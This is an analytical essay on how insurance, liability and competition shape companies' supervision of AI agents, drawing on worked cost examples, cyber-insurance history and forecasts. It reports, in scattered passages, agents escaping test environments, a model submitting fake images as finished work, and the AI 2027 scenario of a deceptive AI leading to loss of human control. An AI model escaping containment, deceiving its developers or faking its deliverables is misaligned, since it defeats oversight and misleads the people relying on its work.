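A company that accepts agent failures as routine may expect an insurer to pay for the worst of them. The insurer then has a financial reason to care how closely the company supervises its agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers can use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents but did not fund the research.

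An insurer can charge a retailer less if it requires clerks to approve large refunds, or make the retailer pay the first part of every loss. It can make this approval a condition of cover, and reject a claim if the retailer broke the condition. It can inspect the agent before selling the policy and again while the policy runs. It can also refuse to cover agents, often through an exclusion, a clause that removes one kind of loss from a policy.

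Insurance can also make companies less careful, because they have less reason to prevent a loss that the insurer will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that this depends on the risk, the customer and the market.

### When a premium changes the decision

Suppose an agent saves a company $2 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $50 million loss, for which the company is liable. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a company that could pay the whole $50 million still gains $1.5 million a year on average. It may well deploy the agent without insurance.

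A company with $10 million in assets has even less reason to hold back. It can lose no more than $10 million, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and the victims bear the other $400,000. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A court can order a company to pay more than it owns, but nobody can collect the excess. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same argument to AI developers whose systems do enough damage to bankrupt them.

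Suppose an approval step costs $300,000 a year in staff time and cuts the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.2%. It lowers the expected loss by $400,000, so society gains more than the step costs. But the small company would save only $80,000 of its own money, so it would not pay for the step. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would save the whole $400,000 and could pass it on as a discount. The table shows each company's average yearly gain, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit.

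| | No approval step | Approval step |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million in assets, uninsured | $1.5 million | $1.6 million |
| $10 million in assets, uninsured | $1.9 million | $1.68 million |
| Either company, insured with the discount | $1.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Either company, insured at a flat $500,000 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |

The discount makes the approval step worthwhile for both companies once they are insured. But the small company earns most by staying uninsured, so it will probably buy full cover only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it. If the insurer charges everyone $500,000 because it cannot check whether anyone approves the agent's actions, the large company will drop an approval step it would have paid for without insurance.

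The discount also depends on the approver paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the approval step would lower the expected loss by $68,000, and an insurer that gave a $400,000 discount for it would lose money.

Insurance can also increase autonomy. A company with $60 million in assets might refuse to run the agent uninsured, since one bad year would nearly ruin the company, but run it if insurance were available for a premium of $500,000. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) want insurance to work this way. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, they object that default human review limits the gains from automation, and propose pricing and insuring the risk of each task.

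### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, describes the coverage each one removes.

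| Form | Type of policy | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". This definition fits the language models inside most agents.

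These forms would hardly affect the refund agent. If it overpays customers, the retailer loses its own money, which general liability insurance does not replace anyway. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, companies need a separate crime policy to cover lost financial assets, and most do not have one. The exclusions matter more for an agent that defames a customer or gives repair advice that leads to an injury.

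The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. As CSIS points out, a defendant could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that represents policyholders, notes that absolute exclusions of this type extend beyond generative AI. Some also list inadequate oversight of AI and statements by chatbots.

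Some cover remains. Another law firm's guide, Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, because many insurers still treat a data breach as a data breach even if AI was involved. So the retailer might be covered if its agent exposed customers' addresses, but might not be if the agent wrongly refused refunds and the customers sued.

### How many insurers use them

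Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. These are regulatory records, not policies, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states could create 40 records without adding the exclusion to any customer's policy.

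Insurers often file forms just to have them ready. AIG, for example, obtained permission to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, according to analysts in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

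Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a news report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. For filings between January and 21 April, the analysts quoted by Big “I” put approvals at just over 41% and rejections below 1%. With so few rejections, the lower approval rate probably reflects undecided cases.

More exclusions may follow. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies after AI developers disclosed in mid-2026 that agents had escaped their test environments.

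Competition discourages broad exclusions, because a customer can leave an insurer that excludes too much. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and described claims so far as very limited. Doyle has an interest in the question, since brokers make money by finding cover for clients, but insurers find it easier to keep covering a risk that has cost them little.

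### Whether exclusions slow companies down

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many and perhaps most American businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. It recommends independent verification of AI systems as part of the remedy. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such verification, sponsored the research.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. In the worked example, a company without insurance still gained $1.5 million a year from its agent. AI developers also operate with far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks but faces claims for billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have kept releasing more capable agents.

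A lack of insurance stops an activity much more reliably when somebody else demands proof of cover. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which nearly all major oil ports require to be insured before they can dock. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off access to insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted. Nobody makes a comparable demand before a retailer uses its own refund agent. A software company that sells refund agents does face such demands, because many business customers refuse suppliers that cannot show relevant cover.

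An exclusion also cannot make a company cautious if nobody there has noticed it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have lost protection "unbeknownst to them". She gives no survey figure, and her company, DLTASKOP, benefits from the worry because it sells evidence about AI risks to insurers. But Fenwick's lawyers also warn that companies may discover the loss of cover only when they make a claim, because insurers can narrow a policy through its definitions without adding an obvious AI exclusion. Large construction companies employ risk managers to watch for such changes, while small contractors rely on their brokers.

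Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies run agents and 40 of them have insurance policies that exclude losses the agents cause. If a quarter of those 40 know about the exclusion, and one in five of the companies that know restricts its agents, only two companies change anything. The other 38 carry on as before, and they or their victims bear losses that an insurer would once have paid. A well-publicised refusal to pay a large claim could quickly change how these companies behave.

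Companies that still have cover may get no signal about risk from their premiums either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent" cover, policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced this risk, so a retailer pays the same premium whether its agent works under supervision or alone. AIUC led the work and would gain if companies replaced silent cover with specialist policies. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overstated for this reason.

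Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed AI adoption because of possible errors and malfunctions. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, separately surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers and found that over 90% wanted cover tailored to generative AI. Neither result shows that a lack of insurance delayed adoption. The leaders in the first survey were worried about errors and malfunctions, which would worry an insured company too.

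### New cover and its conditions

Some insurers have begun selling the AI cover that others are removing. Armilla offers policies of up to $25 million for AI systems that underperform, give false answers or break regulations. Under Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. This gives Munich Re a reason to test the system first, but a target for average accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm a single error could do.

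AIUC covers up to $50 million and has the clearest safety condition. Its customers must be certified against the AIUC-1 standard, and outside evaluators check their agents every quarter. Other insurers ask for less. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about AI governance, and Testudo has promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". A company whose agent would fail an inspection can therefore look for an insurer that does not require one.

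Cowbell will sell a standalone AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes cover for an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval. The policy can cover money that an agent wrongly pays out and usage charges that it runs up when stuck in a loop. It would suit the refund agent far better than general liability insurance does.

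Cowbell's wording refers to limits the customer has set, so a retailer has some reason to write down what its agent may do. But the announced terms do not require any particular approval step. The policy can also pay when the customer's controls fail, which could make the customer less careful about them unless Cowbell checks the controls or makes the customer bear part of the loss.

Insurers' interest in supervision is still tentative. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes Panos Leledakis, who trains insurance professionals, as saying he is starting to see insurers look for human involvement when companies use AI to communicate with clients, and for logs of the AI's output. Leledakis would not call AI governance a standard or decisive criterion.

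Low policy limits weaken the incentive further. In the worked example, a $25 million policy would cover only half the possible loss, so the approval step would save the insurer $200,000 a year instead of $400,000. The step would also reduce the small company's own expected loss by $80,000. The combined saving of $280,000 is slightly less than the step costs, so the company would go without it, whereas it would have paid for the step with a $50 million limit.

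Companies that can buy Cowbell's policy will have waited a year after the standard exclusions for a replacement. Others may wait longer. Trades Coverage found no stand-alone product from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the cover building contractors had lost. The analysts quoted by Big "I" expect some exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. If so, outright refusal will have delayed some agents, and the conditions that replace it could have a more lasting effect by making those agents safer.

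### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurance against computer attacks followed a similar sequence. Insurers sold narrow policies in the late 1990s, gradually removed digital losses from their general policies, and took about 20 years to build a mainstream market. Munich Re valued it at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

The best evidence that insurance affects security is the spread of multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caused an unexpected surge in claims in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. After further losses in 2021, multi-factor login became a common condition of cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making such measures standard, though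 it dates that caution to the 2010s, before the surge.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that insurers' efforts did little to reduce their customers' overall exposure to attacks. Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires, which did not show how a company had configured its safeguards. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Stricter inspections would have driven customers to competitors.

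Insurers also learned little from claims. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because the other side could use it in court. Insurers may even have helped finance further attacks by paying ransoms for their customers.

Schwarcz and Wolff's case rests mainly on how insurers assessed and priced risk, so some individual requirements may still have worked. Multi-factor login was a good candidate because it is a known technique and an insurer can fairly easily check whether a company uses it. An approval step for agents is harder to judge, because the insurer needs to know both that the software prompts for approval and that the person approving reads the request.

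Insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber requirements either. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. A login check can confirm that the refund agent is the retailer's own, but not that a refund is correct. Incidents that reach public databases are not a random sample, so the share among all incidents could be quite different.

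### Could insurers regulate AI?

Supporters of the idea point to older technologies. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and they came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product. Insurers later funded car crash tests. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers' inspectors with part of a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Insurers did not produce that fall alone, because the law had already clarified employers' liability and made them insure their workers.

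Insurers have much less past experience with AI. CSIS lists losses from false or fabricated AI content that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up, to claims and settlements in the hundreds of millions and beyond. Nobody can set a reliable premium from such a short and varied record. Trout and colleagues add that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so even good loss data would soon go out of date. They propose testing each agent and basing its premium on the results. This would work better for wrong refunds, which testers can count, than for disasters too rare to appear in a test.

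A more serious obstacle is that most agents run on the same few models, so an insurer could face claims from thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases below, but the two cases require very different reserves.

| | A typical year | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|
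| Companies fail independently | About $10 million | Rarely more than $20 million |
| One shared fault hits them all | Nothing | $1 billion, once a century on average |

An insurer can manage the independent losses with modest reserves. For the shared fault, it would have to hold $1 billion, buy cover from other insurers with the same concern, or exclude the loss. Trout and colleagues themselves recommend excluding losses from failures at upstream model providers for now. With that exclusion, insurance would encourage each retailer to prevent its own mistakes but would not cover the fault that could affect all of them.

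Governments could cover the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. But a promise of public money creates moral hazard too, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme created it. CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which each operator and then the whole industry pays before the government does.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right that cover will be available, but that would not show that insurers will make agents safer. The cyber insurance market grew large but, in Schwarcz and Wolff's view, did little for security.

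### Who would be liable

A company has little reason to buy liability insurance against harm it would never have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) therefore argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable.

AI developers currently use contracts to shift much of the liability to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a retailer paid $60,000 for its agent in that period and lost $5 million through a fault in the model, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, because the large developers protect their business customers against them.

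A US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If the refund agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger because of a fault in its model, those customers might have a claim against the developer. The developer's contract with the retailer would probably not protect the developer, since the customers never signed it. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

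Developers who expected to pay such claims would have a strong reason to restrict what their agents can do, and they can restrict an agent for every customer at once. This could preserve a limit that individual retailers would have dropped. But retailers might become less careful if victims could sue the developer instead of them, so the effect would depend on how courts divided the blame.

Other lawmakers have moved away from liability or offered relief from it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a revised product liability law now covers software. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer or user of an AI system is not liable for a type of harm if a licensed body has verified the system against that risk. The bill would reward companies for passing an inspection, but it would reduce harm only if the inspection were good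 enough to replace the threat of a lawsuit.

Developers, too, can be unable to pay the damages a court awards. Trout and colleagues consider a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage, more than 300 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover for AI risks. Noema suggests punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses. Courts could impose them after a smaller accident, when the developer could still pay.

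Trout would instead require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others' safety, because a disaster at one would cost them all. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires it.

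## How competition affects caution, and what forecasters expect

A company can have a good reason to wait before it deploys an agent, even if no insurer, court or regulator asks it to. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that when an investment is hard to reverse and its return is uncertain, the option to wait is worth money because the company may learn enough to avoid a mistake. A rival can make waiting much less valuable.

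### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a retailer must spend $100,000 to deploy a refund agent across its business. The agent will turn out to be worth either $180,000 or $40,000, with equal odds. Its expected value is $110,000, so deploying now brings an expected gain of $10,000.

If the retailer waits a year, it can find out which return to expect, perhaps by watching other retailers. It then deploys only if the agent is worth 180, and gains 80. There is a one in two chance of this, and the gain comes a year later, so at a discount rate of 10% waiting is worth

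½ × (180 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 36

Deploying now would make money on average, but it would still be the wrong choice.

Now suppose that a rival will enter during the year unless the retailer has already deployed its agent, and that the rival's entry would cut the return on a good agent deployed later from 180 to 120. Waiting is then worth only ½ × 20 / 1.1, or about 9, so the retailer deploys at once without knowing whether the agent is good.

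This result holds only if starting early keeps the rival out. If the rival will take the same customers anyway, deploying now brings 120 or 40, an average loss of 20, while waiting is still worth 9. This case is probably more realistic for refund agents, because being first to automate refunds rarely wins a retailer the market. The retailer might also lose existing customers while it waits if the rival uses its savings to cut prices, but those losses would have to exceed 29 before starting early made sense.

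| | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10 | 36 |
| Rival enters only if the retailer waits | 10 | 9 |
| Rival enters either way | −20 | 9 |
| No rival, and outsiders bear 40 of the bad result | 30 | 36 |

In the last row, part of the damage from a bad agent falls on other people, such as customers whose addresses it exposes. The retailer then counts the bad return as 80 instead of 40, and waiting is only slightly better than deploying. It would rush if a rival could take 8% of the later good return, compared with about a third if it bore the whole loss. Competition is therefore most likely to overcome caution where companies do not pay for the harm they cause.

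Deploying early may also make sense for a company without a rival. If the retailer could recover all of its 100 when the agent disappointed, deploying now would be worth 40. Renting an agent by the month comes close to this, as long as the retailer keeps its clerks and the agent does no lasting damage.

### Evidence that competition lowers care

Some of the best evidence on competition and care comes from garages that test cars' emissions. The state wants garages to fail polluting cars, but drivers want to pass, and can take their future repairs elsewhere if they don't. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. One more garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed got through.

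The pattern suggests that garages were competing for customers. Garages that tested only one organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Competition had little effect on results for cars from 2001 onwards, for which the rules made cheating harder.

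A company's first rival may matter much more than its fifth. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of older cars to see what happened when a new company entered. The pass rate at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test it rose by about 5 points from 90%, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The effect was strongest where there had been a monopoly, and further rivals added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors.

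Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new company opened, so expecting a rival was enough to lower standards. Air pollution then rose by about 20%. Inspectors had also become more lenient about safety faults, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents. They suggest that drivers who learn of a fault may repair it or drive more carefully even if the car passes. Drivers have much less reason to reduce exhaust fumes that other people breathe.

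The garages are a better model of the firms that inspect and certify agents than of the retailer. A certifier's customers want to pass, whereas the retailer's customers don't want it to run a careless agent. If insurers and lawmakers come to rely on these certificates, competition among certifiers could make the inspections too easy. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single inspector, with companies competing in advance for the contract.

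A study of carmakers also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The study, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, compared carmakers' actual emissions with the competition they faced.

There is an experiment on AI, but it is much less conclusive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants who were paired online, each playing a company in a technology race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. The player in front won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this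 rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then explored other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was weaker.

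The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how careful people would have been without one. The rules also rewarded a tiny lead heavily. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who plays unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of losing it. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for each player if both stay safe. The game is therefore closer to a race between AI developers than to competition between retailers, since a retailer that falls slightly behind loses only some of its customers.

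In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition weakened the influence of ethics reviews at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, even though the reviews formally stayed in place. A retailer's security review could lose influence in the same way. But the argument relies on public documents, and all four companies faced intense competition, so they can't be compared with a company under less pressure.

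Competition can also speed companies up without making them careless. Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026) surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia for *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*. They found that a company's readiness for AI was more strongly linked to its experiments with AI when competitive pressure was higher. More experiments could help a company find its agents' faults early.

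### Evidence that competition raises care

Customers who notice a fault can leave more easily if there is a rival nearby. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more stock when they faced more competition, so that customers found what they wanted. Other studies found the opposite for factories and retailers.

Suppose an approval step costs a retailer $100,000 a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening each year. If the retailer has no close rival, the failure would drive away customers worth $1 million, so the step saves an average of $50,000 a year and the retailer drops it. If the retailer has several close rivals, the failure would drive away customers worth $4 million, so the step saves an average of $200,000 a year and competition leads the retailer to keep it. But if customers hear about only a quarter of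 such failures, the saving falls back to $50,000 and the retailer drops the step.

Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its business after a very visible failure in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. A regulator acted first, so customers alone might not have punished Cruise as hard.

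Buyers can also insist on reliability in advance, as many business customers already insist on insurance, and a supplier that can prove its agent is reliable may be able to charge more. This works for faults that buyers can test for or trace to the supplier. Competition should therefore make companies careful about refund agents that annoy customers, but do less to stop agents from exposing data without anyone noticing.

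### Pressure on managers

Managers can have personal reasons to hurry even when their company would gain by waiting. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) reports a Harris Poll, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, of 600 chief information officers at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 74% said their role would be at risk if AI did not bring measurable business gains within two years, and 85% expected their pay to depend on AI results.

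A two-year deadline makes rare disasters easy to ignore. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe for the company, there is a 98% chance that none happens before the manager's results are due, while the savings show up in every quarter's accounts.

The same poll also contains evidence of caution, since 85% of respondents said that gaps in tracing or explaining what an AI system did had delayed or stopped projects. Dataiku sells software for building and controlling AI systems, so it benefits when managers fear moving too slowly and when they fear losing control. The 85% figure also does not separate projects that started late from projects that never started.

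Chief executives seem to be under similar pressure. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports on a second Harris Poll, conducted in February and March, of 900 chief executives at companies of the same size. In the United States, 72% said their board was pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Across all countries, 56% thought their competitors had better AI strategies than they did.

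Yet chief executives had also become more wary. The share who were confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, and 65% worried more about investing too much in AI than too little. Uncertain regulation had led 51% to delay AI projects, up from 37%, and 79% were concerned about legal exposure from agents. Even so, 83% planned to have agents in full production in 2026. Some may have planned to deploy agents they did not trust, but a company can also trust one well-tested agent in production and doubt that it could manage many.

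Both polls document pressure to use AI, but their published results don't show whether managers removed approval steps because a rival had done so. A manager can also respond to the pressure by deploying more agents under close supervision. In the second poll, 34% of chief executives still did not allow AI to make any decision without human approval.

### The rising cost of waiting

The better agents become, the more a company gives up by waiting. In the retailer's example, if deploying now also saved 27 in the first year, the retailer would no longer gain by waiting, even if it had no rival.

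*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that gives a rough idea of how fast AI agents are improving. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, including product designs, animations and data analyses. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

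The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reported in its newsletter *AISN #76* (2026) that the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Some of the gain up to July may come from a better test set-up. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes how a second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the top model, Fable 5, also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

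From that budget, we can estimate when trying an agent first became worthwhile. The professionals' average fee was $633. If an agent costs $150 per attempt and the client hires a person whenever the agent fails, the average result is as follows.

| | Success rate | Fee saved per attempt | Saving after the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | −$134 |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | $102 | −$48 |
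| November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $111 |

On these assumptions, a client lost nothing by waiting until July, but was giving up $111 per project by November. The real saving could be smaller, because the agent may succeed mainly on cheap projects and somebody has to check its work. AI systems are not yet good enough to do the checking. When the index's developers tried using AI judges, the judges overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold. In one project, that model had submitted fake images of a 3D design, which became obvious only when someone opened the design file.

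The index does not measure how well an agent would handle refunds, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. The scores also do not measure safety, because an ugly logo and a deleted file each count as one failure.

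Progress does seem broad, though. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. The ratings improved steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, the disadvantages of waiting will grow gradually in most departments, and managers will have time to increase autonomy in small steps.

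Fast improvement can also be a reason to wait. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so a company that had reorganised a department around the best agent of October 2025 would soon have wanted to reorganise it again. Companies can avoid this by starting with short contracts and small projects.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Forecasters disagree about how much time companies have left to be cautious. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is among the best-known forecasts of rapid change. In it, a leading American developer automates its own programming in 2027 and then its AI research, so each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster. The developer finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, but a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one of the two endings, the developer continues anyway, and people permanently lose control.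 Cautious retailers could do little to prevent this, because the developer uses the most dangerous systems internally.

It is too early to check the 2027 dates, but the forecasters have already revised their predictions more than once. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

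AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened timelines again, moving Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Newly tested models had done well, and the forecasters concluded that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than their earlier estimate of every 5.5 months. A summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly more.

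The expected date moved back by several years and then forward by more than a year within about 12 months. The forecasts depend heavily on one trend, and a small change in its speed shifts the predicted date a lot, so a company should not plan around any single date. But if mid-2028 is even roughly right, agents on sale after that could improve much faster than they do today, and companies would give up more by keeping people in charge just as the agents became powerful enough to do serious harm.

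### *Gradual Disempowerment*

People could also lose control without any sudden leap in AI's abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers, who can quit or strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, organisations that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't, and ordinary people lose their leverage. These effects reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that favour automation.

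Each step toward agent autonomy can look sensible. A retailer that replaces its refund clerks with a reliable agent saves money and may treat customers better. But a clerk could have refused to carry out an unfair policy, or told a journalist about it. No single retailer has a reason to preserve that check on its own behaviour, and security reviewers would not count losing it as a risk.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing work to losing power. Shareholders still own a retailer that no longer employs any clerks, and voters can still demand laws that require human approval. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rights are secure only while the powerful depend on the people who hold them. Oil-rich states offer some support for this, since many need little tax from their citizens and are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

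*Gradual Disempowerment* implies that companies will rarely restore human control once they have given it up. The paper gives no dates, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But it would count against the paper if companies in a few industries had permanently restored human control without a law forcing them to.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large economic effects will take decades. If they are right, companies have time to correct their mistakes, and each industry's regulators can deal with companies that cut corners.

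The essay's forecast is also too long-term to check yet. So far, agents' abilities have risen much faster than companies' use of AI, which fits that forecast. But *AI 2027* is also compatible with slow adoption, since that scenario depends on how developers themselves use AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Hong (2026) found supporting evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But scores have risen very quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which also consists of work that only people can judge well. The gap could therefore last only a year or two.

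### Gartner's predictions

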